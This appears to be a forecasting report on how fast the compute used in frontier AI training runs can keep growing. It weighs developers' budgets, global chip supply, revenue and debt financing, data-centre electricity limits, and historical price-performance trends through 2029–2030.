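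A $500 million run is only about 1% of OpenAI's budget for the year, or 2% at rental prices. The cost of a run could therefore grow faster than the company's total spending for several years.

The rest of the money goes to serving users and to research, and most research computing isn't used for final training runs either. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research computing in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The remaining research computing spending went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

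These estimates are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's training cost comes from a single video model, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving that model out lowers the company's share to 12.2%. The estimates are also shares of spending rather than of operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

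OpenAI could thus make its final runs several times larger without a bigger research budget. But it would have to give up experiments, which produce the better algorithms that make a given amount of compute more useful.

### Chip supply and a growing share of it

The supply of AI computing power has grown much more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Dividing 2.5x by the 1.49x annual growth in price-performance gives spending growth of about 1.7x a year. This matches Epoch AI's estimate that capital spending at the largest cloud companies is growing about 70% a year.

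A training run can outgrow the supply of chips for a time by taking a larger share of it:

compute of one run = world compute × developer's share × run's share of the developer's compute

Both shares are still small enough to rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 had the computing capacity of about 16 million Nvidia H100s. At 40% utilization, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations in a year. Training GPT-6 Astra took only 0.5% of that.

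OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the operating capacity. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows the delay between a chip's sale and its installation. A longer delay means less operating capacity, and so a larger share for the three companies. The total was probably less than half even with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing, but they use much of it for cloud customers and for recommending content and advertisements.

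If the world's supply of compute keeps growing 2.5x a year, it will rise 16-fold in three years. A training run 125 times larger than GPT-6 Astra's would then need eight times Astra's share of world compute, or about 4%. OpenAI could reach that by tripling its share of the world's chips, from 10–15% to 30–45%, and devoting nearly three times as large a share of its own compute to its largest run. That is possible, but it would leave little room for further growth. If spending instead doubled every year, the largest run would need only 1.7 times Astra's share.

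OpenAI and Anthropic have been gaining share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of world compute and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. If the total grew only 2.5x a year, in line with recent chip sales, they would reach 80% in about three years.

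Once these companies stop gaining share, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Sustaining 4x growth would then require the industry's capital spending to grow about 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of the present US economy. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

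Competition for scarce chips can also lower compute per dollar. GPU rental prices rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and Epoch AI considers demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. A developer who pays 30% more for the same chip gets 23% less compute per dollar. For a while, some of the growth in spending can therefore go to higher prices instead of more compute.

### Revenue and borrowing

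Revenue is the strongest reason to expect budgets to keep growing. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*. Their revenue had grown faster than their spending on compute. You and Bye expect growth to continue if each model improvement opens up new uses, as coding agents did in late 2025.

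They also describe how revenue growth could slow. The jump in 2026 may be a one-time effect of coding agents becoming good enough to sell widely, much as ChatGPT's launch raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold before growth fell to 3x in 2024. Growth may have slowed already, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took about four months to double again. If combined revenue tripled in each of the next three years, it would reach $2.8 trillion, about 2.5% of the present world economy.

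Developers can also spend money before they earn it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to fund data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced the project. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Google's TPUs and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

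Larger companies backed most of this debt. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of it, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion for the TPUs without a guarantee, evidently relying on Anthropic's own prospects, but they charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt.

The large technology companies that build most data centres have also kept increasing their spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, slightly less than they planned in July, because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion after suppliers fell behind in delivering capacity.

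However, these companies can no longer pay for it all from current income. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at five of them was growing 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing only 23%. It projected that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that this had happened by the end of October. On trend, Meta's spending would have overtaken its cash in the third quarter of 2027, but *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it did so about a year early. Meta's share price fell even though its earnings looked strong at first glance.

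A company with negative cash flow can keep building. All five were still profitable in June, and FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, new shares and leasing. But negative cash flow makes further growth depend more on what investors think of AI, which can change much faster than companies can build data centres.

Financial analysts expect spending growth to end soon. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their average forecast for capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, with little change from then until 2030. If chips keep the same share of that spending and price-performance grows 49% a year, the computing power sold in 2029 will be only 4.7 times as much as in 2026, instead of 16 times. A training run 26 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's would then need nearly six times its share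 of the supply, and one 125 times as large would need about 27 times its share.

### Electricity and the machine of 2030

Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their supercomputer trends from xAI's Colossus to June 2030. By then, the leading machine would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. The buildings would add roughly $90 billion. They consider the chips and the money attainable, but 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no existing industrial facility needs that much. They therefore expect electricity to become the main limit and push developers to train across several sites.

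Construction has so far been faster than the extrapolation, which projected that the leading machine would have the capacity of 500,000 H100s in June 2026 and a million in June 2027. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 already had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s by November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has been doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3x a year.

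Growth looks slower over the next few years. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about 2.2x growth a year from Colossus 2. OpenAI's plans also imply a slowdown. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will have grown 2.5x a year since 2025, down from 3x. With more efficient chips, its computing power would grow faster, at about 3.3x a year.

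Even the machine projected for 2030 could not keep up with the 5x trend on its own. It would perform 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations in nine months at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, while the trend, extended from GPT-6 Astra, reaches 4.2 × 10²⁹ by June 2030. Developers could make up the difference by training across several sites or at 8-bit precision.

The 5x trend could continue for another year or two, because one run takes a small part of a developer's budget and of the world's chips. Three years at that rate would require several shares to rise together while runs kept getting longer. An increase of 26- to 46-fold by September 2029 fits the evidence better. Flat spending is less likely, but it could happen if investors lost confidence.

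### Extending the price-performance trend

The history of other technologies is most useful for projecting compute per dollar. Many of the technologies in the MIT and Santa Fe datasets improved at fairly steady rates for decades, which supports extending the price-performance trend for three more years.

If yearly changes are independent and have a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a log scale, as Farmer and Lafond's data imply for AI chips, the error in a three-year forecast has a standard deviation of 0.55, which is a factor of 1.7 in either direction. If spending stayed flat, compute would then most likely grow between 1.9-fold and 5.8-fold over the three years.

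Those records don't show how much one company will pay for a single training run. A forecast that ignores this difference can be far too high, as the slowdown in the TOP500 list of supercomputers after 2008 shows. At the earlier growth rate, total performance would have risen about 93-fold in the next seven years. Each processor kept getting faster at the same rate, but buyers almost stopped adding processors to their machines, so total performance rose only about 21-fold.
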